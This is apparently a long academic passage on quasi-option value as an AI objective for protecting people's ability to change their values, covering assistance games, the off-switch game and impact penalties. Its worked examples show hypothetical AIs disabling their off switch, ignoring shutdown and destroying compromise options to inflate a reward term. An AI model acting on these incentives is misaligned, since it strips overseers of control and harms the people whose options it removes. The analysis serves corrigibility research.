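Economists have also approached the matter from the other end, by asking what a person's wish to keep options open reveals about the tastes they expect to have. In the setting of Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, a person chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later. The person ranks all menus consistently and never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. Kreps needs one more axiom: if adding some items to a menu brings no gain, adding them still brings no gain after the menu has grown in other ways. Anyone whose ranking meets these conditions chooses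 as if they gave each menu A the value

V(A) = Σₛ max U(a, s),

where the maximum is over the items a in A, and s runs over a list of possible future tastes. This has the form of V_L, with a future taste in place of a fact. Each U(a, s) already includes the probability of the taste.

Suppose an education authority decides today which languages a school will be equipped to teach in, and parents will choose among them later. Parents with the first taste value the majority language at 3 and the minority language at 1. Parents with the second taste value them at 0 and 2. Summed over the two tastes, equipping the school for either language alone is worth 3 (3 + 0 or 1 + 2), and equipping it for both is worth 3 + 2 = 5. An authority that was certain of the parents' later taste could not strictly prefer having both languages to having either one alone, since one of the single-language options would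 already include the language the parents would choose. The authority's strict preference for both therefore shows that it is uncertain. Its QOV is 5 − 3 = 2, because an authority that had to choose the language today could get only 3.

An AI can't infer from such choices how likely people think each change of values is. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) explain in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that the choices depend only on probability multiplied by strength of taste. In the example, parents might have an even chance of acquiring the second taste and then value the minority language at 4, or one chance in ten of acquiring it and then value the language at 20. With the first taste rescaled to match, the parents rank all menus the same way in both cases.

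In Kreps's setting, even the list of future tastes is uncertain. Dekel and colleagues describe a person who always prefers the menu with more items on it. This ranking is perfectly consistent with a list of tastes in which the person is always indifferent between some items, and also with one in which the person never is. Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries over items. If later tastes obey the standard rules for choice under risk, this determines the list of tastes but not their probabilities.

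Other evidence can separate the probability of each future taste from its strength. Dekel and colleagues sketch a case in which a diner does not know what food they will want but knows that money will matter to them as it does now, so money provides a fixed yardstick. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, separates tastes from beliefs by letting the ranking of menus vary with observable events. Ahn and Sarver (2013) add data on what people later pick. If people correctly anticipate their later choices, the two kinds of data together determine both the probabilities and the relative strengths of the tastes. This is promising for meals, which people choose repeatedly, but a society abandons an official religion only once, and nobody can observe how often it would have done so.

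People also want flexibility for reasons they cannot spell out. Nehring (1999) interprets the preference for flexibility as a response to contingencies the person has not foreseen, and Dekel and colleagues take a similar view. Someone may be unable to name any value that their grandchildren will hold and they do not, yet still give something up to keep their grandchildren's options open. The mathematics represents this person as if they had a list of future tastes in mind.

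Kenneth Arrow applied the same idea to freedom. For a person who does not yet know their own preferences, he proposed measuring the freedom in a set of options by the expected utility of the best one. *Freedom and Social Choice* (Arrow 2006), a commentary on Amartya Sen's work, gives this "flexibility" interpretation mild support. On this measure, an option adds no freedom if the person would not choose it under any preferences they might come to have. That will seem wrong to anyone who thinks closing a border takes something even from people who would never have left. If they are right, QOV captures only part of what people lose when they lose the option to change their values.

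### Whose values judge the outcome

Kreps's condition that larger menus are never worse does not hold for everyone. Someone who keeps sweets out of the house prefers the smaller menu, because they expect a craving and do not want to satisfy it. Dekel and colleagues allow for such people by giving some future tastes a negative weight in the sum, which means the person would rather not be able to satisfy those tastes. The person judges today whether a later taste counts for or against an option.

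Whether QOV is positive depends on the same judgement. Suppose a government can either close a minority-language school now, which is irreversible, or leave the decision to the next generation. Under present values, a closed school is worth 2 and an open one 1. There is an even chance that the next generation will hold new values, under which a closed school is worth 0 and an open one 4. If the school is still open, the next generation will close it if values have not changed and keep it open if they have.

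Let w be the weight the government gives to the new values if they emerge, and 1 − w the weight it gives to the present ones. The worth of each policy and the resulting QOV are as follows.

| Weight w | Close now | Commit to keeping it open | Leave the choice open | QOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

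QOV can be negative here, unlike in the standard model, because later decision-makers will act on their new values whether or not the present government approves. Judged by present values alone, leaving them the choice is a risk that the government would pay to remove.

The case for w = 0 is serious. People today can act only on the values they have now, and a person who abhors cruelty has no reason to help a future cruel self. But an AI that scored outcomes this way would count every change of mind as a loss, so it would have an incentive to prevent the changes that QOV was supposed to protect.

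Setting w = 1 favours those who will live with the result. Beltratti and colleagues' planner does this to respect what later generations may prefer. In their model, the planner cannot affect how tastes change. But an AI that influences what people value could score well by making them want whatever is easiest to supply.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes an intermediate position in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He argues that a person who expects to change should rank outcomes by a weighted average of the values they hold at different times. On this view, each self has a claim, somewhat as each member of a society does. In the school example, a weight of just over 0.2 is enough to make leaving the choice open better than closing the school at once. But the averaging rule does not specify the weight, and reasonable people could defend figures above or below 0.2. They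 might also want different weights for different changes, which a single number in an AI's objective could not express.

### Moral learning and mere change

Giving weight to people's ability to change their values is easier to justify if a change of values is a kind of learning. People who came to think slavery was wrong generally thought that they or their ancestors had been mistaken, whereas someone who comes to prefer salad to steak isn't correcting a mistake.

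Suppose there is a right answer about the worth of the school, and that the new values, if they emerge, have a probability r of being right. Otherwise the present values are right. The table then applies with r in place of w, and leaving the choice open is better than closing the school if r is above 0.2. The government can accept this without favouring its successors, as long as it admits that it could be wrong and that they may be in a better position to know. QOV carries over most directly under this interpretation, which resembles the assumption behind AI systems that learn a fixed set of preferences from people's behaviour.

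Unlike a mere change of values, learning from evidence can't be expected to move people's beliefs in a particular direction. An expected drift such as Γ = 1.25 therefore can't be pure moral learning about the worth of the forest. It may come from a new use, like the medical discovery, which makes the forest more valuable only once people know of it, or from a predicted change of taste.

On the other view, new values are merely different, and w measures how much regard the present owes to the people who will hold them. QOV can still apply on this view. Almost everyone would let a diner's taste that evening decide the order, even though nobody thinks the diner discovers a moral truth on the way to the restaurant. The case is different when the change is unwelcome. If a majority may come to despise a minority, there is little reason on either view to give the majority's new values weight, and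 QOV may be negative. People entrench constitutional rights to remove value-change options of this kind. An AI that assigned a positive value to every value-change option would count such a right as damage.

Many changes fit neither description well. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on two philosophers who studied such changes. L. A. Paul argued that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, can alter a person's values in ways they cannot assess beforehand. This makes QOV hard to calculate, because its formula requires a figure today for how good each outcome would be under values that nobody yet holds. Agnes Callard described aspiration, in which a person works towards a value they do not yet fully understand, as when a student takes up classical music in the hope of coming to love it. The student already regards their later judgement as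 better than their present one, which is a reason to give it a high weight even if no fact about music determines which judgement is right.

Ji also takes up Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new life, being converted to it by coercion, and drifting into it. The distinction concerns how a person changed, and someone who drifted into a life may still be happy with it. If how people changed matters, two generations with identical values might deserve different weights because one reasoned its way to those values and the other was manipulated into them. A calculation that used only the final values would give both generations the same weight. Ji warns that a probability or score from an AI can make such a future look more settled than it is. The same warning would apply to the even chance in the school example if an AI had supplied it.

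### Comparing strength across old and new values

All these sums depend on the assumption that a 4 under the new values means twice as much as a 2 under the old ones. People's choices do not show this, because the next generation would make the same decision about the school if it valued an open school at 1 instead of 4, with a closed one still at 0.

The difference affects what the government should do today. If later values get full weight and closing the school now would also save the present generation something worth 1, closing is worth 2 in total. If the new values rate an open school at 4, leaving the choice open is worth 3, so the government should wait. If they rate it at 1, leaving the choice open is worth 1.5, so the government should close the school. QOV is 0.5 in both cases, so the error would come from the rest of the calculation.

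Beltratti and colleagues avoid the problem by writing old and new utility as multiples of one function. In the model where only consumption matters, α and β could never be observed, because multiplying a generation's utility by a constant doesn't change how fast it uses the stock. When people also value the stock, their later choices show how much consumption they would give up to keep it. Those choices measure a change in v only if we assume the value of consumption hasn't changed. Dekel and colleagues' example uses money as the fixed measure in the same way, which works well for a diner but badly for a society that may become more ascetic or more acquisitive, because the value it places on money and consumption would then change too.

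Another method is to rescale each set of values so that its worst and best outcomes are the same distance apart. In the school example, that distance is 1 under present values, so the new values would run from 0 to 1 and the government should close the school. The method treats people with different values evenly, but it cannot reflect that one generation cares more about its school than the last one did.

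Some comparisons need no common scale. If we judge by later people's own values, leaving the school open for them to decide is at least as good as closing it, whichever values they hold, and better if they hold the new ones. An AI could establish this without knowing how probable or how strong any of those values are. But it could not establish how much the present generation should give up to keep that choice open, which it would need to know to weigh a value-change option against a saving of 1.

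## Does an AI that expects to learn people's values need a separate term?

The main objection to giving an AI a separate term for quasi-option value (QOV) is that it would count QOV twice. A planner that is uncertain about people's values and expects to learn more about them already compares acting today with V_L, the value with learning, which includes QOV.

Double counting QOV can lead to the wrong decision. In the earlier example of a project that costs 1 and pays 4 or 0, waiting is worth 3b/2, of which b/2 is QOV. At b = 0.6, waiting is worth 0.9 and acting is worth 1, so the planner should act. If a designer adds the QOV of 0.3 again, waiting appears to be worth 1.2 and the planner delays, losing 0.1. The same mistake occurs at every b between 1/2 and 2/3.

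A planner that ignores learning does need the term. At b = 0.8 it values waiting at 0.8, so it acts, although waiting is worth 1.2. Adding the QOV of 0.4 corrects the decision.

Many real systems probably lie between these two planners. Suppose a planner already counts a fraction f of the QOV. At b = 0.6, adding the full term produces the wrong decision if f is above 1/3. At b = 0.8, the planner decides correctly without any term if f is above 1/2. So a designer can't set the size of the term without knowing how much of the QOV the planner already counts.

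### Assistance games

The best-developed model of an AI that expects to learn is the assistance game, in which a person and an AI share a reward that depends on something only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally. The game starts with a randomly drawn state s and parameter θ, which now describes what the person wants. At each step the person and the AI act, both receive a reward that depends on s, θ and their actions, and the environment moves to a new state. The AI never observes θ. It starts with some beliefs about θ, revises them as it watches the person, and tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards.

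Rohin Shah and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a given pattern of human behaviour, the AI's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step while part of the situation stays hidden. If p is the AI's current belief about θ, the best plan satisfies

W(s, p) = max E[ R + b·W(s′, p′) ],

where the maximum is over the AI's actions, R is the immediate reward, and s′ and p′ are the next state and the next belief. The AI will choose its next action after its belief has moved to p′. It therefore chooses first and averages afterwards, as in V_L, and W already includes QOV.

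Shah and colleagues compared this kind of AI with one that learns a reward function before acting on it. An AI that learns and acts at the same time can plan around feedback it has not yet received. In one of their examples, an assistant has to bake a pie before it knows which filling the person wants. It makes the dough first, because every pie needs dough, and leaves the filling until later. It does this without an explicit reward for keeping the choice open. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites the same work as showing that the assistant also reduces its uncertainty where this matters for its decisions.

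The "delayed specification" game in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the version closest to Arrow and Fisher's model. The AI learns the true reward function at a set time and can learn nothing about it before then. The value of the state it has reached by that time is the best result attainable from that state under each possible reward function θ, averaged over θ. This value is V_L with the reward function as the unknown.

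Only small assistance games can be solved exactly, and until recently researchers had tested them only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm built at most 7% of the goal structure, even with modifications. Their method predicts the person's actions and the rewards, then searches ahead using those predictions. The assistant trained this way built 27% and reduced the number of building actions a simulated person took from 200 to 158. When a human player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

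This is good evidence that an AI can learn a goal during a task and act on it at scale. But it provides little evidence about irreversible actions, because either player can break a misplaced block. The goal also stays fixed throughout each game.

### The off-switch game

An assistant that values learning might also have a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this with a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, who knows U although the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which is worth E[U], or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait. A rational person will then allow the action if U is at least 0 and switch the robot off otherwise, so proposing is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's incentive to defer is

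Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The person's answer is immediate and free, so the first term is V_L and the second is V_P, the value without learning. Δ therefore equals QOV. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot may book a hotel for its owner. The robot believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, she approves with probability 0.6 and gains 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The incentive to ask falls from 8 to 0.5 because the robot is more confident that the booking is good for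 her.

This incentive is so small that the robot does better to book without asking if the owner's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth points out that the robot still values information. At an error rate of 2%, hearing the answer and then deciding for itself is worth 40, but doing whatever the owner says is worth slightly less. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, which corresponds to V_L ≥ V_P, covers only learning that leaves the learner free to choose. Deference gives that choice to someone else, and its value can be negative, as QOV was for the government that judged its successors' choices by present values alone.

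Delay can also remove the incentive to defer. In the project example U is 3 or −1, so Δ is 0.5 if the answer is immediate. If the answer takes a period to arrive, deferring is worth 3b/2, and at b = 0.6 the robot should act without asking. People's values may take decades to change, so an AI that discounts the future heavily may have little reason to wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for people who sometimes err. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

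Δ = σ²m − |μ|c.

Here m is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and c is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty raises σ² and favours deference, while a person whose choices track U poorly has a low m, which weakens the case for it. In one of their examples, a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, when people have bounded rationality, the robot leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

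### Planners that leave learning out

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, claims that expected-value optimisation systematically underweights QOV because it treats a decision as a one-shot calculation, and that this creates a bias towards irreversible action.

The claim is right about an optimiser that compares acting now with never acting. In the project example, this optimiser assigns waiting a value of V_N = 0 and acts at every b, although at b = 0.8 it would gain 0.2 by waiting. But QOV and Dixit and Pindyck's option value, which Li also cites, are both differences between expected values, so an optimiser that plans over several steps and includes future observations in its model fully accounts for QOV.

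Planning over several steps is not enough without those observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it had replaced all the possible functions with their average. Such an agent can plan many steps ahead and still value waiting at only V_P.

A one-shot optimiser isn't always biased towards irreversible action either. It can err by permanently rejecting a project that later information might have justified, or a trial that would have been informative.

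Li's description does fit some ways of training AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rewarding each response separately discourages the model from asking clarifying questions, because the benefit of a question comes in later turns. A developer could correct this by adding a term that rewards useful questions, or by rewarding whole conversations. The second remedy doesn't require a separate estimate of QOV.

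The case for a separate term is stronger when an AI's value target is fixed at the end of training. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a person's preferences may switch even once, an agent that never uses feedback after acting makes mistakes in proportion to how long it runs. In the proof, one action is right before the switch and another after it, and the switch is equally likely at any time. Even the best agent without feedback is then wrong about a quarter of the time. An agent that updates after its first mistake following each switch makes mistakes in proportion only to the number of switches.

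Developers often limit how far a model may depart from a trusted earlier version while it pursues a learned reward. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that this does not repair a reward that has gone out of date. A QOV term would not repair it either, but it could discourage the AI from acting irreversibly before people replace the reward. Because the AI learns nothing in the meantime, developers would have to estimate what people might learn and how much this could change their decisions.

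Short planning horizons create a similar gap. Suppose b is 0.95 per year and the news about the project arrives in five years. Waiting for it is worth 1.5 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 1.16. A planner that looks only three years ahead misses the news, values waiting at 0.95 at most, and acts. A designer can extend the horizon or add an estimate of what lies beyond it, as chess programs do when they evaluate a position without playing out the game. A QOV term is one way to include the value of later learning in that estimate, if it is not already included.

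### Confidence in the wrong values

The case against a separate term also assumes that the planner gives some probability to the values people may come to hold. In the earlier minority-language school example, an AI that gives no probability to the new values expects the next generation to close the school anyway. Its QOV is therefore zero, and it will close the school at once if doing so saves anything. If the new values in fact have an even chance and count fully, closing at once loses 2.

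A term that the AI calculates from the same beliefs would also be zero. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of how a mistaken model removes the incentive to accept correction (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for an assistance game). One action yields 2 − 52θ and the other yields 1, with θ equally likely to be 0 or 1. A person who knows θ tells the AI which action to take. One AI in ten has a sign error and believes that the first action yields 2 + 52θ. This AI expects 2 or 54 from the first action, so it takes that action whatever the person says. In 5% of cases the AI is faulty and θ is 1, so the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the total expected value is negative however the person behaves.

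Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it. Nothing the person could reveal about θ would change the AI's choice, so its QOV is zero, and giving QOV more weight would have no effect. Building in obedience to the instruction works in Carey's basic example, raising the expected result to 0.9, but fails if the AI can avoid situations where people could give the instruction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related negative result for agents that maximise expected reward while uncertain about the state of the world. In its setting, shutdown yields zero reward from then on, while states that people consider catastrophic still yield positive reward, so an agent that updates its beliefs about the world perfectly may still have no reason to stop.

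Even a correct list of possible goals may not be enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the first shape, while placing it at the side or on top is equally good for the second. If the robot gives the first shape probability p and sees the person place a block at the side, its new probability is 2p/(1 + p), which is below one half whenever p is below 1/3. So if the person wants the first shape but the robot begins more than two-thirds sure of the second, it will build the second whichever move the person makes.

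The robot makes this mistake because it assumes the person acts as if alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a robot can infer the right shape in one step if it assumes the person chooses moves partly to communicate. Their proof applies to a special class of games in which the person has a distinct move for each goal. People who are changing their values may have no such move, especially if they cannot yet say what they are coming to want.

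The "fully updated deference" argument concerns an AI that expects to become confident. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Russell's research centre. An AI defers because people know something it does not. If it can learn what they know by watching them, it will eventually have no reason to defer. It can foresee this now, so it may prefer to prevent a shutdown, finish learning and then act.

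In the project example, suppose people know whether U is 3 or −1 but give the wrong instruction 10% of the time. Deferring is worth ½(0.9 × 3) − ½(0.1 × 1) = 1.3. If the AI could disable its off switch and find out U from records, it would get ½ × 3 = 1.5. Acting immediately is worth 1, so the AI has reason to wait in either case, but its QOV is highest if it takes the later choice away from people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limit of their model, in which the person pressing the switch is the AI's only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as dependent on what other information is available, calibrated uncertainty, and reasonably rational human instructions.

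Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI that has correctly learned people's values would be right to resist a mistaken shutdown. In their view, the danger comes from initial beliefs that rule out people's true values. An AI that is certain people want paperclips, and unsure only of the colour, will ask about colour and treat every other objection as noise. The reply is sound about outcomes, but the difficulty is then to write initial beliefs that include the right values and let evidence identify them. If nobody can do that reliably, people need a way to overrule the AI that does not depend on its estimate of what they would teach it.

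The argument also exposes a gap in QOV as an objective for AI. The formula for V_L assumes that someone will make a well-informed choice later but does not specify who. If the purpose is to protect people's ability to change their values, it is not enough for an AI to keep every option open for itself.

### Change that is not learning

An assistance game usually has one fixed θ, which the person already knows. An AI built on this assumption will interpret a change of values as error. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to two sets of values, and assumes that each of a community's yearly choices reflects the community's true values with probability 0.9. After ten years of the same choice, the odds in favour of the corresponding values are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If the community then changes its mind, the AI's estimate of QOV is close to zero when the change begins,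 and the AI needs ten years of contrary choices to return to even odds.

People may also still be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers assistants for people who learn by trying the alternatives. An assistant that ignores this learning can leave them worse off than they would be with no assistant.

A designer can let θ change over time, and V_L then includes the value of being able to respond to those changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the person's preferences may differ in every round. But the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence it. An AI that talks to millions of people can influence their preferences. Neth warns that even the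 hotel robot's proposal might change its owner's preferences. A larger QOV term would not remove an AI's incentive to make people's values easier to satisfy.

With a fixed θ, there is only one set of values to satisfy. Once θ can change, the designer also has to choose the weight w from the school example, and better inference about what people will want cannot determine w.

If designers can settle that weight and write a reasonable model of how values change, the AI can maximise V_L and needs no separate term. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, doubt that AI can identify people's changing goals well enough for this. They propose an objective based on people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, which requires no estimate of the goals people actually hold. This avoids the need to predict changes in values, but without an estimate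 of what people will want, the AI cannot judge how much a particular option is worth to them.

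## How could the term be written, and what would it reward?

To calculate quasi-option value (QOV) over people's values, an AI would need a forecast of what they may come to value, a set of policies they could then choose from, a rule about who chooses, and a baseline. No published AI objective appears to include this calculation, so the formula below is built from the economists' definitions.

### The parts of the formula

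Let θ be a set of values that people may hold when they next decide, and p(θ) its probability. Let Π(s) be the policies that people could still choose and put into effect in situation s, and U(π, θ) the worth of policy π judged by the values θ. If worth can be compared across different values, then

V_L(s) = Σ p(θ) · max U(π, θ)

V_P(s) = max Σ p(θ) · U(π, θ)

QOV(s) = V_L(s) − V_P(s)

Each sum is over the values θ and each maximum is over the policies in Π(s). V_L is the expected outcome when the best policy is chosen separately for each θ, and V_P is the highest expected outcome that a single policy can achieve across all θ.

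The list of values can include only those that someone has thought of. *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013) distinguishes questions that a clairvoyant could answer, such as whether a coin will land heads, from possibilities so unexpected that nobody thinks to ask about them. Many of people's future values will be unexpected in this way, so the formula gives them a probability of zero.

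The set Π(s) should contain only policies that people can choose for themselves, not options that only the AI could use.

The designer measures the AI's effect against a baseline s₀, the situation if the AI does nothing. If s₁ is the situation after the AI acts, the fall in V_L is V_L(s₀) − V_L(s₁). If the designer compared s₁ with the starting situation instead, the AI would also be held responsible for options that people closed themselves, which would give it a reason to stop them.

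Other work contains some of these parts. Chávez and Shachter define a "flexibility value", which also equals an expected best outcome minus a best expected outcome, but they apply it to a host who is unsure about the weather. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the value of information to decide when an assistant should ask its user a question. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) gives an agent's objective a weighted term for leaving a question open, but these are questions the agent might investigate. None of the three measures how much people's ability to change their values is worth.

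### Destroying the compromise

Suppose a region is choosing a language policy for its schools. Policy A, teaching only in the majority language, is worth 10 if the majority's present view persists and 0 if the dissenters' view prevails. Policy B, separate minority-language schools, is worth 0 in the first case and 10 in the second. Policy C, bilingual schools, is worth 8 in either case.

If each view is equally likely to prevail, people who know which one has prevailed choose A or B and get 10, so V_L is 10. People who must choose today do best with C, so V_P is 8 and QOV is 2. These figures change as follows when an AI removes policies.

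| Policies still open | V_L | V_P | QOV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| A and B | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A and C | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| C only | 8 | 8 | 0 |

An AI that maximises QOV gains 3 by destroying the bilingual schools. Nobody benefits from their loss, and people who had to choose before the question was settled would expect 5 instead of 8. The AI would still make a net gain if it also damaged the majority-language schools so that A yielded only 6, because V_L would then be 8 and V_P would be 5, leaving QOV at 3.

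The incentive arises because QOV is calculated by subtracting V_P, the value people can expect if they learn nothing, so an AI can increase QOV by lowering V_P. QOV is therefore large when ignorance is very harmful, and an AI can make ignorance more harmful by removing whatever protects people from its effects.

Chávez and Shachter's party example has the same property. An outdoor party is worth 100 in sun and 0 in rain, an indoor party 40 and 50, and a porch party 90 and 20. If sun and rain are equally likely and the host will learn the weather before choosing, QOV is 75 − 55 = 20. Removing the porch option raises QOV to 75 − 50 = 25.

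*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) studies such changes in general. In one example, a doctor can either put an injured hand in a cast or leave it alone. If the doctor can also prescribe gentle exercises, a reasonable choice when the diagnosis is unclear, a test that shifts the doctor's beliefs only slightly becomes worthless. Bilingual schools (C) have the same effect. C is the best choice whenever the dissenters' chance of prevailing is between 20% and 80%, so a survey that moved the estimate from 50% to 60% or 40% would be worth nothing. Without C, the same survey would be worth 1.

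Destroying a compromise doesn't always raise QOV, however. Whitmeyer proves that removing options cannot make information more valuable for every initial belief and every source of information, unless the removed options, or all the remaining ones, were never worth choosing. Suppose the dissenters have a 10% chance of prevailing, and a survey will raise this to 30% with probability 1/3 or lower it to zero with probability 2/3. With all three policies open, people will choose C after the first result and A after the second, so QOV is 1/3. Without C, they will choose A in both cases, so QOV is zero. An AI that maximised QOV would therefore protect the bilingual schools in this case, though it would destroy them if the dissenters had an even chance of prevailing.

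An AI could also raise QOV, under any beliefs, by creating new decisions that people can get wrong. This follows from De Lara's (2026) *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, which proves that one decision problem makes any information at least as valuable as another problem does only if it is equivalent to that other problem plus a separate decision. Suppose the AI introduces a compulsory choice of examination language, which is worth 0 if the choice fits the prevailing view and −10 if it doesn't. At even odds, V_L remains 10 but V_P falls from 8 to 3, so QOV rises from 2 to 7 even though people gain nothing from the new choice.

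### Penalising falls in V_L

Removing options can never raise V_L. Under any given values, the best policy in a smaller set is at most as good as the best in a larger set that contains it, so the average across values can't rise either. V_P can't rise for the same reason, but V_L − V_P can, because V_P may fall further than V_L.

A designer can therefore subtract a penalty from the AI's task reward:

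λ · max(0, V_L(s₀) − V_L(s₁)),

where λ is the weight on lost options. With λ = 1, removing B at even odds costs the AI 1. Removing C costs it nothing, but no longer earns it anything either. This is safer than a reward for QOV because the AI can't profit from destroying an option.

The result depends on people choosing the best policy by the values they then hold. Suppose they will confuse A and B 30% of the time. If V_L allows for this error, it is 7 when they are left to choose between A and B. Removing both and imposing C would raise V_L to 8, so the penalty would not prevent an AI from taking the decision away. To protect people's right to choose even when the AI doubts their judgement, the designer has to calculate V_L as if they will choose well. The drawback is that the AI will sometimes leave them a choice they make badly.

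The penalty also gives the compromise no protection, since C is never the best policy once people know which view has prevailed. But they may have to choose before then. If the question will be settled in time with probability k, the situation is worth

k·V_L + (1 − k)·V_P = V_P + k·QOV.

At k = 0.8, this is 9.6 with the bilingual schools and 9 without them. A penalty on falls in this quantity would lower the AI's score by 0.6 for removing C. Removing options can't raise this quantity either, because neither V_L nor V_P has a negative weight.

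The formula also limits the weight a designer can safely put on QOV. In an objective that already counts V_P, the right weight is k, which is at most 1. With a weight of 1.5, the objective would be worth 11 with the bilingual schools and 12.5 without them, so the AI would destroy the schools. Double counting has the same effect. An AI that already counts V_L and also receives QOV would value the situation at 12 with C and 15 without it.

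Using only the total V_L can also hide a loss for one side behind a gain for the other. Suppose the AI removes the minority-language schools and spends the money on the majority's, raising A's payoff to 12. V_L is then ½·12 + ½·8 = 10, so the AI receives no penalty, although the dissenters' best outcome has fallen from 10 to 8.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, propose a penalty that avoids this. It is the closest published AI objective to the one discussed here, although it does not calculate V_P or QOV. Let Q_r(s, a) be the total reward the AI can expect under reward function r if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible, and let ∅ be doing nothing. They define

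Impact(s, a) = E_r[ max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0) ].

The AI calculates the loss separately under each possible reward function before averaging, so gains under one cannot offset losses under another. In the schools example, if people make the later choice, the AI that closed the minority-language schools to improve the majority's has an impact of ½·2 = 1.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also change when the penalty applies. Earlier methods subtract it from the reward the AI uses to plan, which discourages any plan with a large impact. The new method subtracts it only when the AI chooses its next action, so the AI can begin an ambitious plan, pause just before a step that would destroy an option, and learn more about what people want.

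They tested this in a simulated kitchen where flour can become dough or pasta, and dough can become cake or avocado toast. None of these steps is reversible. In one test, the AI received two conflicting reward functions, one strongly favouring cake and the other toast, and both gave pasta a small reward. It had to combine them into a set of possible reward functions, each with a probability. The AI left the flour unused only when the method of combining them allowed for the possibility that both sources were wrong about cake and toast and that only pasta mattered. Under the other methods, none of the possible reward functions made the flour worth saving.

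### The probability of the dissenters' view

If the dissenters' view prevails with probability p, removing B lowers V_L by 2p, so dissenters with no chance of prevailing would get no protection. The loss is 1 at even odds but only 0.2 at 10%, where V_L falls from 10 to 0.9·10 + 0.1·8 = 9.8. In the 10% case, with λ = 1, the AI would close the minority-language schools for any saving above 0.2. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that their own method also protects a way of acting roughly in proportion to its probability.

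Raising λ is a poor remedy. When the probability is 10%, λ would have to be 5 to deter the AI from closing the schools for a saving of 1. That would also multiply the penalty for every other lost option by five, including options that people are quite likely to want.

The loss also depends on whether the bilingual schools still exist. If they have already closed, removing B at 10% lowers V_L from 10 to 9, which is five times the loss when they are open. The AI could argue that closing the dissenters' own schools does little harm because the bilingual schools remain as a compromise, and later close those too. A penalty would count 0.2 for the first closure and 0.8 for the second, so it would still count the full loss of 1.

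The penalty therefore depends heavily on who sets p. An AI that set p at 1% would reduce its own penalty for closing the schools to 0.02. Using the dissenters' present share of the population would avoid relying on the AI's judgement, but that share doesn't measure p, because a view that 10% of people hold today may be spreading quickly or dying out.

Telling the AI to be very uncertain would not work either. In their off-switch model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An overconfident AI is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is ineffective, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. In the school example, an AI that used 50% when the true figure was 10% would reject every saving between 0.2 and 1, all of which would be worth taking.

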